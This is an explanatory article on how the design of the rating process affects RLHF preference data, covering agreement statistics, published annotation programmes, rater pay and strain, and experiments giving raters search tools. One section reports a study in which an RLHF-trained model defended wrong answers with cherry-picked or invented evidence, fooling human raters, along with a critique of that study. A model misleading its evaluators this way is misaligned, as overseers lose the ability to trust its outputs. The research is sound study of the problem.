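# Improving preference data for RLHF through the design of the rating process

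## How preference data are collected and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of response people prefer when they compare responses to the same prompt. Developers rely on these comparisons because nobody has found a formula for a good response that a computer could optimise directly. The people who compare responses are raters, whom other authors call annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, and the records of their choices are preference data. OpenAI set out the now standard version of the method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

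Raters choosing between two answers can make mistakes because they do not know the subject, are short of time, or take "helpful" to mean something the developer did not intend. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the rating process, which includes the instructions, criteria, sources, tools and time raters are given, and whether they must give reasons or discuss the case with someone else. Some of the proposed criteria come from medical ethics, chiefly beneficence (promoting a person's welfare) and non-maleficence (not causing harm). A change to the process may lead raters to agree more often, make their choices more accurate, or improve the model trained on those choices, but none of these effects guarantees the next.

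### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a nine-month-old with a cough can have a spoonful of honey. Response A advises against honey before the first birthday, because it can carry spores that cause infant botulism, a rare and dangerous paralysis. Response B is warmer and reassures the parent that a little pasteurised honey is fine, since the heating kills the bacteria. B is false because pasteurising leaves the spores alive, but a rater who does not already know this cannot tell from the wording.

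The two responses being compared usually come from the model in training or a closely related model. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that comparisons of such responses train a model better than comparisons of responses from unrelated models. The rater reads the two responses side by side and marks a point on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only whether the rater chose A or B. The data then no longer distinguish a rater who found A slightly clearer from one who chose A knowing that following B could poison a child.

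Many developers buy preference data from vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks in Lambert's example. The early batches contain more waste because the raters and the buyer are still calibrating. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. He also stresses that a single choice shows only that one response was better than the other, even though both may be false.

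The choices go into a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. Suppose the reward model puts A one point above B. Training widens the gap a little if the rater picks A and narrows it if she picks B. The push is about 2.7 times as strong when she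 picks B, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the response she didn't pick. A mistaken choice therefore has the strongest effect where the reward model already had the order right, though experiments are needed to show how much such mistakes damage the finished model.

The formula also rests on assumptions about how raters choose, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Every response is assumed to have one fixed true value for its prompt. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal error, and picks the response that looks better to her. The difference between her two errors is an independent draw from a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Together, these assumptions imply the formula. They also imply that raters most often pick the worse response when the two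 true values are close, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also notes.

Rating errors need to centre on zero so that they cancel out across raters. If raters as a group like reassurance, their errors on the honey question do not cancel, and the reward model gives reassurance a higher score because it cannot separate the shared bias from quality. Lambert lists several well-known biases of this kind, towards long answers, tidy formatting, a strong opening and agreement with the user's own views. The formula also cannot distinguish a pair that splits raters evenly because the two answers are equally good from one that does so because everyone guessed.

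*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other assumptions about the pattern of choices: preferences run in a consistent order, one number can represent quality, and it makes no difference which rater judged which pair. These assumptions often fail in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they judge each pair by a different criterion. It also cites a proof that when raters want different things, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

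Preference data are also sparse. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, had gathered over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models by the time Sun and colleagues described it. In reward modelling, by contrast, they point out that each response is typically compared with only one other, and only once. The reward model has to estimate a response's value from its similarity to other responses, so one rater's judgment of a response also affects the scores of responses that no rater has read.

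In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Raters take no part in this step. If their earlier choices trained the reward model to score confident reassurance above a correct warning, the language model learns to give confident reassurance in place of correct warnings.

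### Where the process can change

Developers can intervene at several points before the rater's choice becomes a label. In the honey case the options would look like this:

- Clearer instructions could tell raters what to do with an answer that is pleasant but doubtful, and show them examples.
- The criteria could change. In place of "Which is better?", the rater might answer separate questions about accuracy, benefit and possible harm, with a rule for cases where the answers conflict.
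- Sources could include a search engine, a medical reference work or an AI assistant. Any of them might correct the claim about pasteurising, and a bad one might repeat it.
- The developer could require a justification, the reasons a rater writes for a choice.
- Two raters who disagree could discuss the pair and vote again.
- Five people could judge the pair instead of one, or a paediatric nurse instead of a layperson. The developer then needs a rule of aggregation, a way of combining several judgements into one label or score.

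These options interact. Giving reasons is a different task for a rater with a search engine than for one without. If an experiment introduces several changes at once, researchers cannot tell which of them affected the results.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Agreement between raters is the easiest thing to measure about a rating process because it requires no correct answers. It does require at least two people to judge the same items, which often doesn't happen in ordinary preference data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected new ratings of pairs from an Anthropic dataset but could not compare its agreement figure with agreement in the original data, because only one person had originally judged each pair.

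Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand and belongs in any report, but some of it is due to chance. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing a coin would agree on about half the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two raters sort items into categories. It compares the observed agreement Po with the agreement Pe that one would expect if each rater kept her overall habits but labelled items independently of the other:

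kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Weighted kappa counts near misses on an ordered scale as smaller disagreements, and a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two raters.

Correcting for chance agreement can give very different kappa values for the same raw agreement. Suppose two raters label 100 responses "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 80. If each rater calls 50 responses safe, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. If each calls 90 responses safe, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

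| | Each rater says "safe" half the time | Each rater says "safe" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 40 | 80 |
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Statisticians have long treated the right-hand column as a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a starker example in which raters agree 90% of the time, 90.5% agreement is expected by chance, and kappa is −0.05. They favour measures that are less affected when one label is much more common than the other, such as Kilem Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid graders judged search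 results, and one question was whether a document fully resolved the query. Graders said yes only 11.8% of the time, and their answers had a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

The low kappa does reflect a real disagreement, though. In the second case each rater flagged ten responses as unsafe, and no response appears on both lists. This lack of overlap matters to a developer who wants raters to catch dangerous answers, and neither 80% nor 0.76 shows it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests reporting two or more measures. When labels are rare, the table of counts should be reported with them.

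Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits large annotation projects because it accepts any number of raters, any type of scale and missing ratings, so each rater needs to rate only a fraction of the items. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) compared alpha with Fleiss' kappa in simulations. With complete data, the two gave practically the same values. When the researchers deleted half the ratings at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa, which must drop every item with a missing rating, underestimated it by more than 20%. Alpha is as sensitive as kappa to imbalance in how often each label occurs, which is one reason Zapf and colleagues warn against fixed cut-offs and against comparing values across studies.

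The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Geijer and colleagues give four questions for choosing among its versions: whether the same raters score every item, whether they represent a wider population of raters, whether the study will use single scores or averages, and whether consistently stricter scoring counts as disagreement. The last question separates the ICC for exact agreement from the ICC for consistent ordering. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that if the ICC for consistent ordering is higher, some raters are systematically harsher or more lenient than others.

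Interpreting a published ICC requires knowing whether it describes a single rating or an average of several. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, the ICC was 0.572 for a single grade and 0.802 for a panel's mean grade. The second figure was higher because averaging three or more grades cancelled errors that differed from person to person, not because any individual grader became more reliable. Averaging would not have removed any error that the graders shared.

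### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, the extent to which repeated judgements match. The repeated judgements can also come from one person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) mixed five repeated questions into its raters' work, and their answers matched their earlier ones 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Validity is the extent to which a judgement captures what it should capture. For a factual question, researchers can check validity by comparing the judgement with a gold label, a reference answer that usually comes from carefully checked work.

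If ten raters judge the honey pair without sources, all ten may prefer B, which reads well and comforts a worried parent. They would then agree perfectly, and might well give the same ratings a month later, but all ten would be wrong according to a paediatrician's gold label.

Agreement between raters is only loosely connected to their accuracy. If two raters agree on 80% of a set of yes-or-no factual questions, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20%. Their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 10%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 90%, if they are right every time they agree. Higher agreement widens this range. At 90% agreement, it runs from 5% to 95%. Agreement is still worth measuring, because low agreement on factual questions proves that someone is making mistakes.

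Many comparisons have no gold label because they depend on taste or on values about which people may legitimately differ. Ratings of these comparisons can still be invalid if they don't measure what the developer intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". She gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated, so she passes every test of consistency. But if the developer meant "emotionally supportive", her ratings measure something else, and fixing this requires a better question.

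### Why more agreement may not mean a better process

If kappa rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after a developer changes the instructions, raters are agreeing more. They might understand the task better, or the new instructions might equally have given them all the same shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. Discussion can also raise agreement, whether raters are persuaded by the best argument or defer to the most confident speaker. An AI assistant can raise it through over-reliance, which means that raters follow the assistant's judgement when it is wrong and so make the same mistakes.

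Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their judgement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate course judge 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, with two students judging each item. When the researchers removed the pairs with the widest disagreements, about 13% of the total, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. If the removed pairs are the hard ones, as the honey question might be, the dataset is worse even though kappa is higher. Changing the mix of prompts can also change kappa, as the two cases with 80% raw agreement show.

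The same experiment has a finding that I would not expect any agreement statistic to reveal.

 

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each student judged the same responses in two formats, once by rating every response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two responses in a pair. Agreement between students on which response was better was nearly the same in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences inferred from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. But each student's own preferences matched across the two formats in only 60% of cases, so the choice of format affected the labels, and the agreement figures gave no reason to prefer one format over the other.

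To test a new rating process, researchers can randomly assign raters to the old or the new process, give both groups the same items, and score their factual judgements against gold labels that neither group has seen. Comparing kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, before and after the change is not enough. Even a clear gain in accuracy may not improve the trained model, since the corrected labels may be too few to affect the reward model or may concern prompts that users seldom send. To find out, researchers have to train one model on each set of labels and compare the models' answers.

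## What published annotation programmes reveal about rater conditions

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published an account of how they collected preference data for an early chatbot. The accounts describe working programmes rather than experiments, so they show what the developers did more clearly than which choices improved the ratings.

### How three developers chose and instructed their raters

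For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, choosing them largely by how well they agreed with its researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model responses, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' labels on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

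The raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so a single careless ranking could add many bad labels. OpenAI rewrote the instructions as the project went on. It dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. It also told raters to put helpfulness first while it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who found the reassuring honey answer more helpful but doubted its accuracy would have had reason to choose it under the first rule and reject it under the second.

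Anthropic checked its raters much more lightly. It recruited US workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk (MTurk), found that about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data, and judged those 20 mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were. Anthropic reasoned in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that people who write well probably also judge well, and that writing is easier to spot-check. It did not filter raters by agreement, and it mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. It told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

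An appendix to *Llama 2* (2023) describes the four tests that Meta gave prospective raters. The first was a 50-minute examination in grammar, reading and writing. In the second, candidates answered questions about sensitive topics and how to rank responses, and 80% of their answers had to match Meta's criteria. The third had 31 questions, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote their own responses. Those who passed wrote prompts, chose between two responses, and marked how much better the chosen one was, under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way. It left out of the safety data every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

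*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Screening by agreement with experts removes people who misunderstood the task, but it also favours people who share the experts' tastes and mistakes. For example, if Meta's team had wrongly believed that pasteurised honey was safe for babies, a paediatric nurse who answered correctly would have lost a mark.

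### What the agreement figures measure

| Programme | Judgements compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters who supplied the training data, with one another | Raw agreement | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separate, unscreened raters, with one another | Raw agreement | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Raters with Anthropic's researchers | Raw agreement | About 63% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | Three raters per comparison, 7-point scale | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
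| Llama 2, safety | Three raters per response, 5-point scale | Gwet's AC1/AC2 | 0.70 to 0.95 |

These figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 pairs and measures how often raters agreed with the researchers, not with one another. The researchers called it poor, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.26. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which researchers agreed with Scale AI's raters only 46% of the time on summaries. Random guessing would have given 25% there, so the corrected figure is 0.28, slightly higher than Anthropic's despite the lower raw agreement.

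Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, plausibly because training averaged out some mistakes peculiar to individual raters. But the model did not reliably prefer accurate answers. In one test it strongly preferred a fluent answer about American elections that wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270 over an honest "I don't know". People had written both answers, and Anthropic suggests the model may have failed because it had trained only on machine-written ones.

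The InstructGPT raters could rank responses as tied, so chance agreement is not simply 50%. The unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened raters did, so the comparison gives no evidence that screening raised agreement. It also does not prove that screening lowered agreement, because OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random.

Meta's AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales that counts near misses as partial agreement. Both Llama 2 ranges come from evaluations of finished models, so they don't measure agreement on the comparisons used to train the reward models. On helpfulness, agreement was lower when the two models were about equally good and higher when one was clearly better. On safety, agreement was highest where violations were rare. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's responses, but raters found violations in only about 4% of responses from the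 34-billion-parameter version. As the earlier example of 100 responses showed, AC1 can be high even when two raters never flag the same response, so 0.92 is weak evidence that Meta's raters caught the same violations.

The difficulty of the pairs also affects the training data. Meta's safety reward model predicted the rater's choice in 94% of the safety test pairs where the rater called one response "significantly better", but in only 55% where the rater called the difference negligible or was unsure. A developer comparing two closely matched models should therefore expect low agreement even if it treats its raters well.

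InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about ten percentage points more often than Anthropic's raters agreed with researchers. Stricter screening might explain part of the gap, but so might differences in the prompts, the models, the instructions, the option to declare a tie, or who was being compared. The records don't show how much each of these contributed. Conditions also changed within Anthropic's programme, where the pool of raters shifted during the project and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved. Meta reports that example answers bought from different vendors led to markedly different models, which suggests that how vendors work matters but doesn't show which of their practices made the difference.

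### Pay, workload and exposure to distressing material

OpenAI asked its raters about the job in a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. All 19 said the instructions made their task clear, 17 said the pay was fair, and 6 found the work repetitive. These results are good, but about half the workforce did not reply, and satisfied workers may have been more likely to do so.

Anthropic's account shows how the form of payment can affect the work. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, so their hourly earnings fell when some of the models began responding more slowly. Raters pointed this out and Anthropic raised the rate. Payment by the task also means that a rater earns nothing extra for spending five minutes looking up infant botulism. The researchers found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but MTurk workers were faster and produced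 about 80% of the data.

Press reports describe much harsher conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws on several from 2023 and 2024, including a *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic. Together, the reports describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive text, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Most of this evidence concerns people who moderated content or labelled unsafe text, and much less concerns people who compared chatbot responses. The same vendors may employ both groups, and preference raters also see prompts about suicide or abuse. According to the paper, however, public sources rarely reveal whether the same people do both jobs or what raters read before comparing responses.

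Preference datasets also reveal little about rater conditions. They often include timestamps, but they do not reliably identify which rater made which choice, and they usually omit workload, breaks and support. Lambert noted that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with a full record of its human preference data. Some recent disclosures concern AI raters instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tülu 3, an open family of models documented in 2025. Using an AI rater avoids fatigue and the question of fair pay, but the rater's biases can carry over to the model being trained.

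### How shared conditions could shift many ratings at once

Tired or hurried raters might guess. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as one who pays attention to some pairs and, on the rest, picks either response with equal probability. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would prefer response A to response B. If raters guess on a fifth of the pairs, A's share falls to 74%. The data still favour A but understate the difference between the responses.

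Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work. It becomes a bias when it alters the recorded choices. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to advice.

If a fraction f of the ratings comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the share of choices it receives becomes:

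observed share = original share + f × δ

Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting response and an alternative, but strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, the comforting response wins 53% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits this share exactly scores the comforting response 0.12 points higher.

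Reinforcement learning can enlarge this small advantage. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and the lower the penalty's weight, λ, the more a difference in reward matters. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of producing the comforting response over the other by exp(0.12/λ). The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Real training does not reach this optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but does not predict its size.

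Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because each new batch would contain it too. If raters who share a workplace also make similar choices, they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain, but the change in the average comes from f × δ. Agreement statistics could miss the shift entirely, because raters who shift together still agree. Testing the reward model on held-out choices from the same workforce could also miss it.

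The algebra follows from the assumptions, but all the numbers are illustrative. The evidence that strain is common comes from related kinds of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that we don't yet know whether strain changes preference ratings, by how much, or whether it does so for many raters at once.

A developer with full records could start to answer these questions by checking whether raters' choices drift over a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while holding the topic, model version and instructions constant. Drift that disappears under these controls would count against the hypothesis. A cleaner test would be to give raters the same kinds of pairs at random points in a shift. Another would be to compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, which would require ethical review.

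Outsiders can examine only the finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot that would give 200 prompts, ranging from bereavement to plain factual queries, to three successive training stages of a Tülu 3 model and measure how quickly and strongly the responses validate the user. The pilot would test whether the measurements work, but it could not show that strained raters caused any pattern it found, since a developer might have made its model comforting on purpose.

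### Test questions and bonuses when no answer is known to be right

The usual way to catch careless raters is to hide test pairs with gold labels among the ordinary ones, then retrain or drop raters who score badly on them. The honey pair would make a good test because it has a correct answer. Many preference pairs have none, and for these the developer often uses an expert's choice as the key. A rater who disagrees with the expert may be careless or may just have different tastes.

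Agreement with an expert is a weak test of whether a rater is paying attention when attentive people often disagree. Suppose 70% of attentive people prefer A to B. Two of them chosen at random, such as a rater and an expert, will agree on this pair 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A rater who tosses a coin without reading the responses will agree with the expert 50% of the time, only eight percentage points less. Low agreement caused this kind of difficulty in OpenAI's 2019 project. OpenAI had given Scale AI instructions and about 100 worked examples, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that Scale's quality control suffered because even people who understood the task the same way often disagreed.

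Liu and colleagues propose checking raters by showing them the same pair again later and recording whether they make the same choice. This allows for differences in taste. If attentive raters repeat their choice 80% of the time, they score 30 points above someone choosing at random, compared with eight points when they are checked against an expert. The number of checks needed to distinguish attentive from random raters rises roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so comparison with an expert would take about 14 times as many.

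Consistent ratings can still be invalid. The rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass this check, and so might one who secretly gives the pairs to a chatbot, if the chatbot's answers are stable.

Developers can also tie pay to the results of such checks. Liu and colleagues analyse two schemes for an employer who cannot see how much care a rater takes. One pays a bonus to raters whose score passes a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the score. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could observe quality directly, but more checks reduce the loss. With four times as many checks, the loss falls to about a quarter with steadily rising pay and to slightly less than half with the threshold bonus. No other scheme reduces the loss at a faster rate than steadily rising pay as checks are added. These results come from a mathematical model in which raters choose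 how much care to take and guess at random when they take none.

Real raters can earn a bonus without reporting their own preferences. If the bonus depends on matching an expert, they have a financial incentive to guess what the expert would say. If it depends on consistency, they can quickly earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer response.

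## Experiments that give raters sources and search tools

Better pay and better checks can make raters more careful, but a careful rater can still choose the wrong answer about honey if she doesn't know that botulism spores survive pasteurising. She has to look it up or be shown a source. Earlier work had shown why raters need such help, and two studies from 2025 measured its effect. Skywork AI, a developer of open reward models, scored the reward models trained on its raters' choices, and Google DeepMind scored its raters against gold labels.

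### Confident wording and short deadlines

Raters often have little to judge a response by except how it sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and a separate group scored their overall quality. The researchers then labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the responses actually contained.

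The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious responses contained more errors. The researchers' labels are a weak gold standard because the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased.

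Asking raters a separate question about accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because a bad overall impression of a response can lower their accuracy rating. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

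Access to a source may not help raters who lack the time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 raters saw a model's answers to questions about long stories, with the model's argument for each answer. They had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

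Each rater judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF training, without knowing which were which. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but raters approved its answers more often. In one version, they accepted wrong answers 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model defended its wrong answers by picking evidence selectively from the story or inventing it. In a parallel test, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and were allowed to run it. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

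Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the claim about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, the model could not answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never received the story. A model that cannot find the right answer, trained against a reward model that cannot check it, can learn little except how to sound convincing. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because people judging long texts also work with limited information.

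Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They restored the story to both the language model and the reward model, so it is unclear which model's access mattered more. They also did not repeat the test on people. Wen and colleagues' raters did accept many wrong answers under time pressure, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce such answers. Wen and colleagues' study and Hosking and colleagues' study both used models from around 2023, so the size of the errors may be different with current models.

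### What Skywork's raters gained from guidance and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how rating conditions affect the reward model trained on the ratings. The team started with a reward model already trained on filtered preference data, had the same raters judge new pairs under three conditions, and then trained on the results. This comparison was separate from the team's larger experiments on how much data a reward model needs.

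- With the responses only, raters saw the conversation and the two responses.
- With item-specific guidance, they also saw notes that a language model had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for choosing.
- Under the full protocol, they also followed detailed written rules and could use search engines, general AI assistants and models specialised in subjects such as mathematics. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could not leave the judgement entirely to an AI.

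The researchers evaluated each reward model by its average score on several public benchmarks, which test whether a reward model gives its highest score to the best of two or more responses.

| Ratings added | Average score | Gain over the starting model | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | | |
| Responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With item-specific guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
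| Full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The raters judged different pairs in each condition so that they could not remember their earlier choices. The three sets of pairs had similar mixes of tasks, but reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point difference between guidance and no guidance is barely larger than that, so it may be partly due to differences between the sets. The full protocol's gain of 2.1 points is harder to explain this way.

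The 2.1-point gain cannot be credited to search, however, because raters received the search engine together with AI assistants, a way to run code and a longer set of rules. Any of these could have produced most of the gain. The benchmarks cover mathematics and programming as well as factual knowledge, so an improvement in programming alone would raise the average. If the raters worked through the conditions in order, they also had the most practice when they reached the full protocol.

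A separate comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues makes it less likely that raters simply passed on what their AI assistants told them. When language models filtered a set of preference data without human labels, the reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. However, the assistants that raters consulted may have been better than the models that did the filtering, and a rater can question an assistant until it gives a useful answer.

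Skywork could isolate the effect of search by randomly assigning raters to four groups, with a search engine, an AI assistant, both or neither. All four groups would follow the same guidance and written rules and judge the same pairs of responses.

### How accurate DeepMind's raters were

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy directly, using 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, from late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking voted on whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority vote became the gold label. Ordinary raters recruited through the online platform Prolific then judged the same sentences.

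Even the raters without assistance could research the claims online, so the experiment compares people doing their own research with people who also receive material collected by an AI.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

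| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Single raters, unassisted | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unassisted raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unassisted raters on the hard cases | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with evidence-assisted raters on the hard cases | 91.3% |

The AI was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, its verdict was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. The combined system therefore used the raters' votes on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This produced about 30 more correct labels than using the AI alone. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it reported the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

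### Why a majority vote gained so little

Each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings in this first round, so one might expect voting to remove more of the errors. Suppose five raters judge every sentence, each has a 75% chance of being right on every one, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

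DeepMind's raters were almost exactly that accurate on average, but their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same round, still well short of 90%. The calculation fails because some sentences are harder than others and raters share misconceptions. The next table shows three imaginary sets of sentences, each with a single-rater average of 75%.

| Chance that a rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
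|---|---|---|
| 75% on every sentence | 90% | Nearly 100% |
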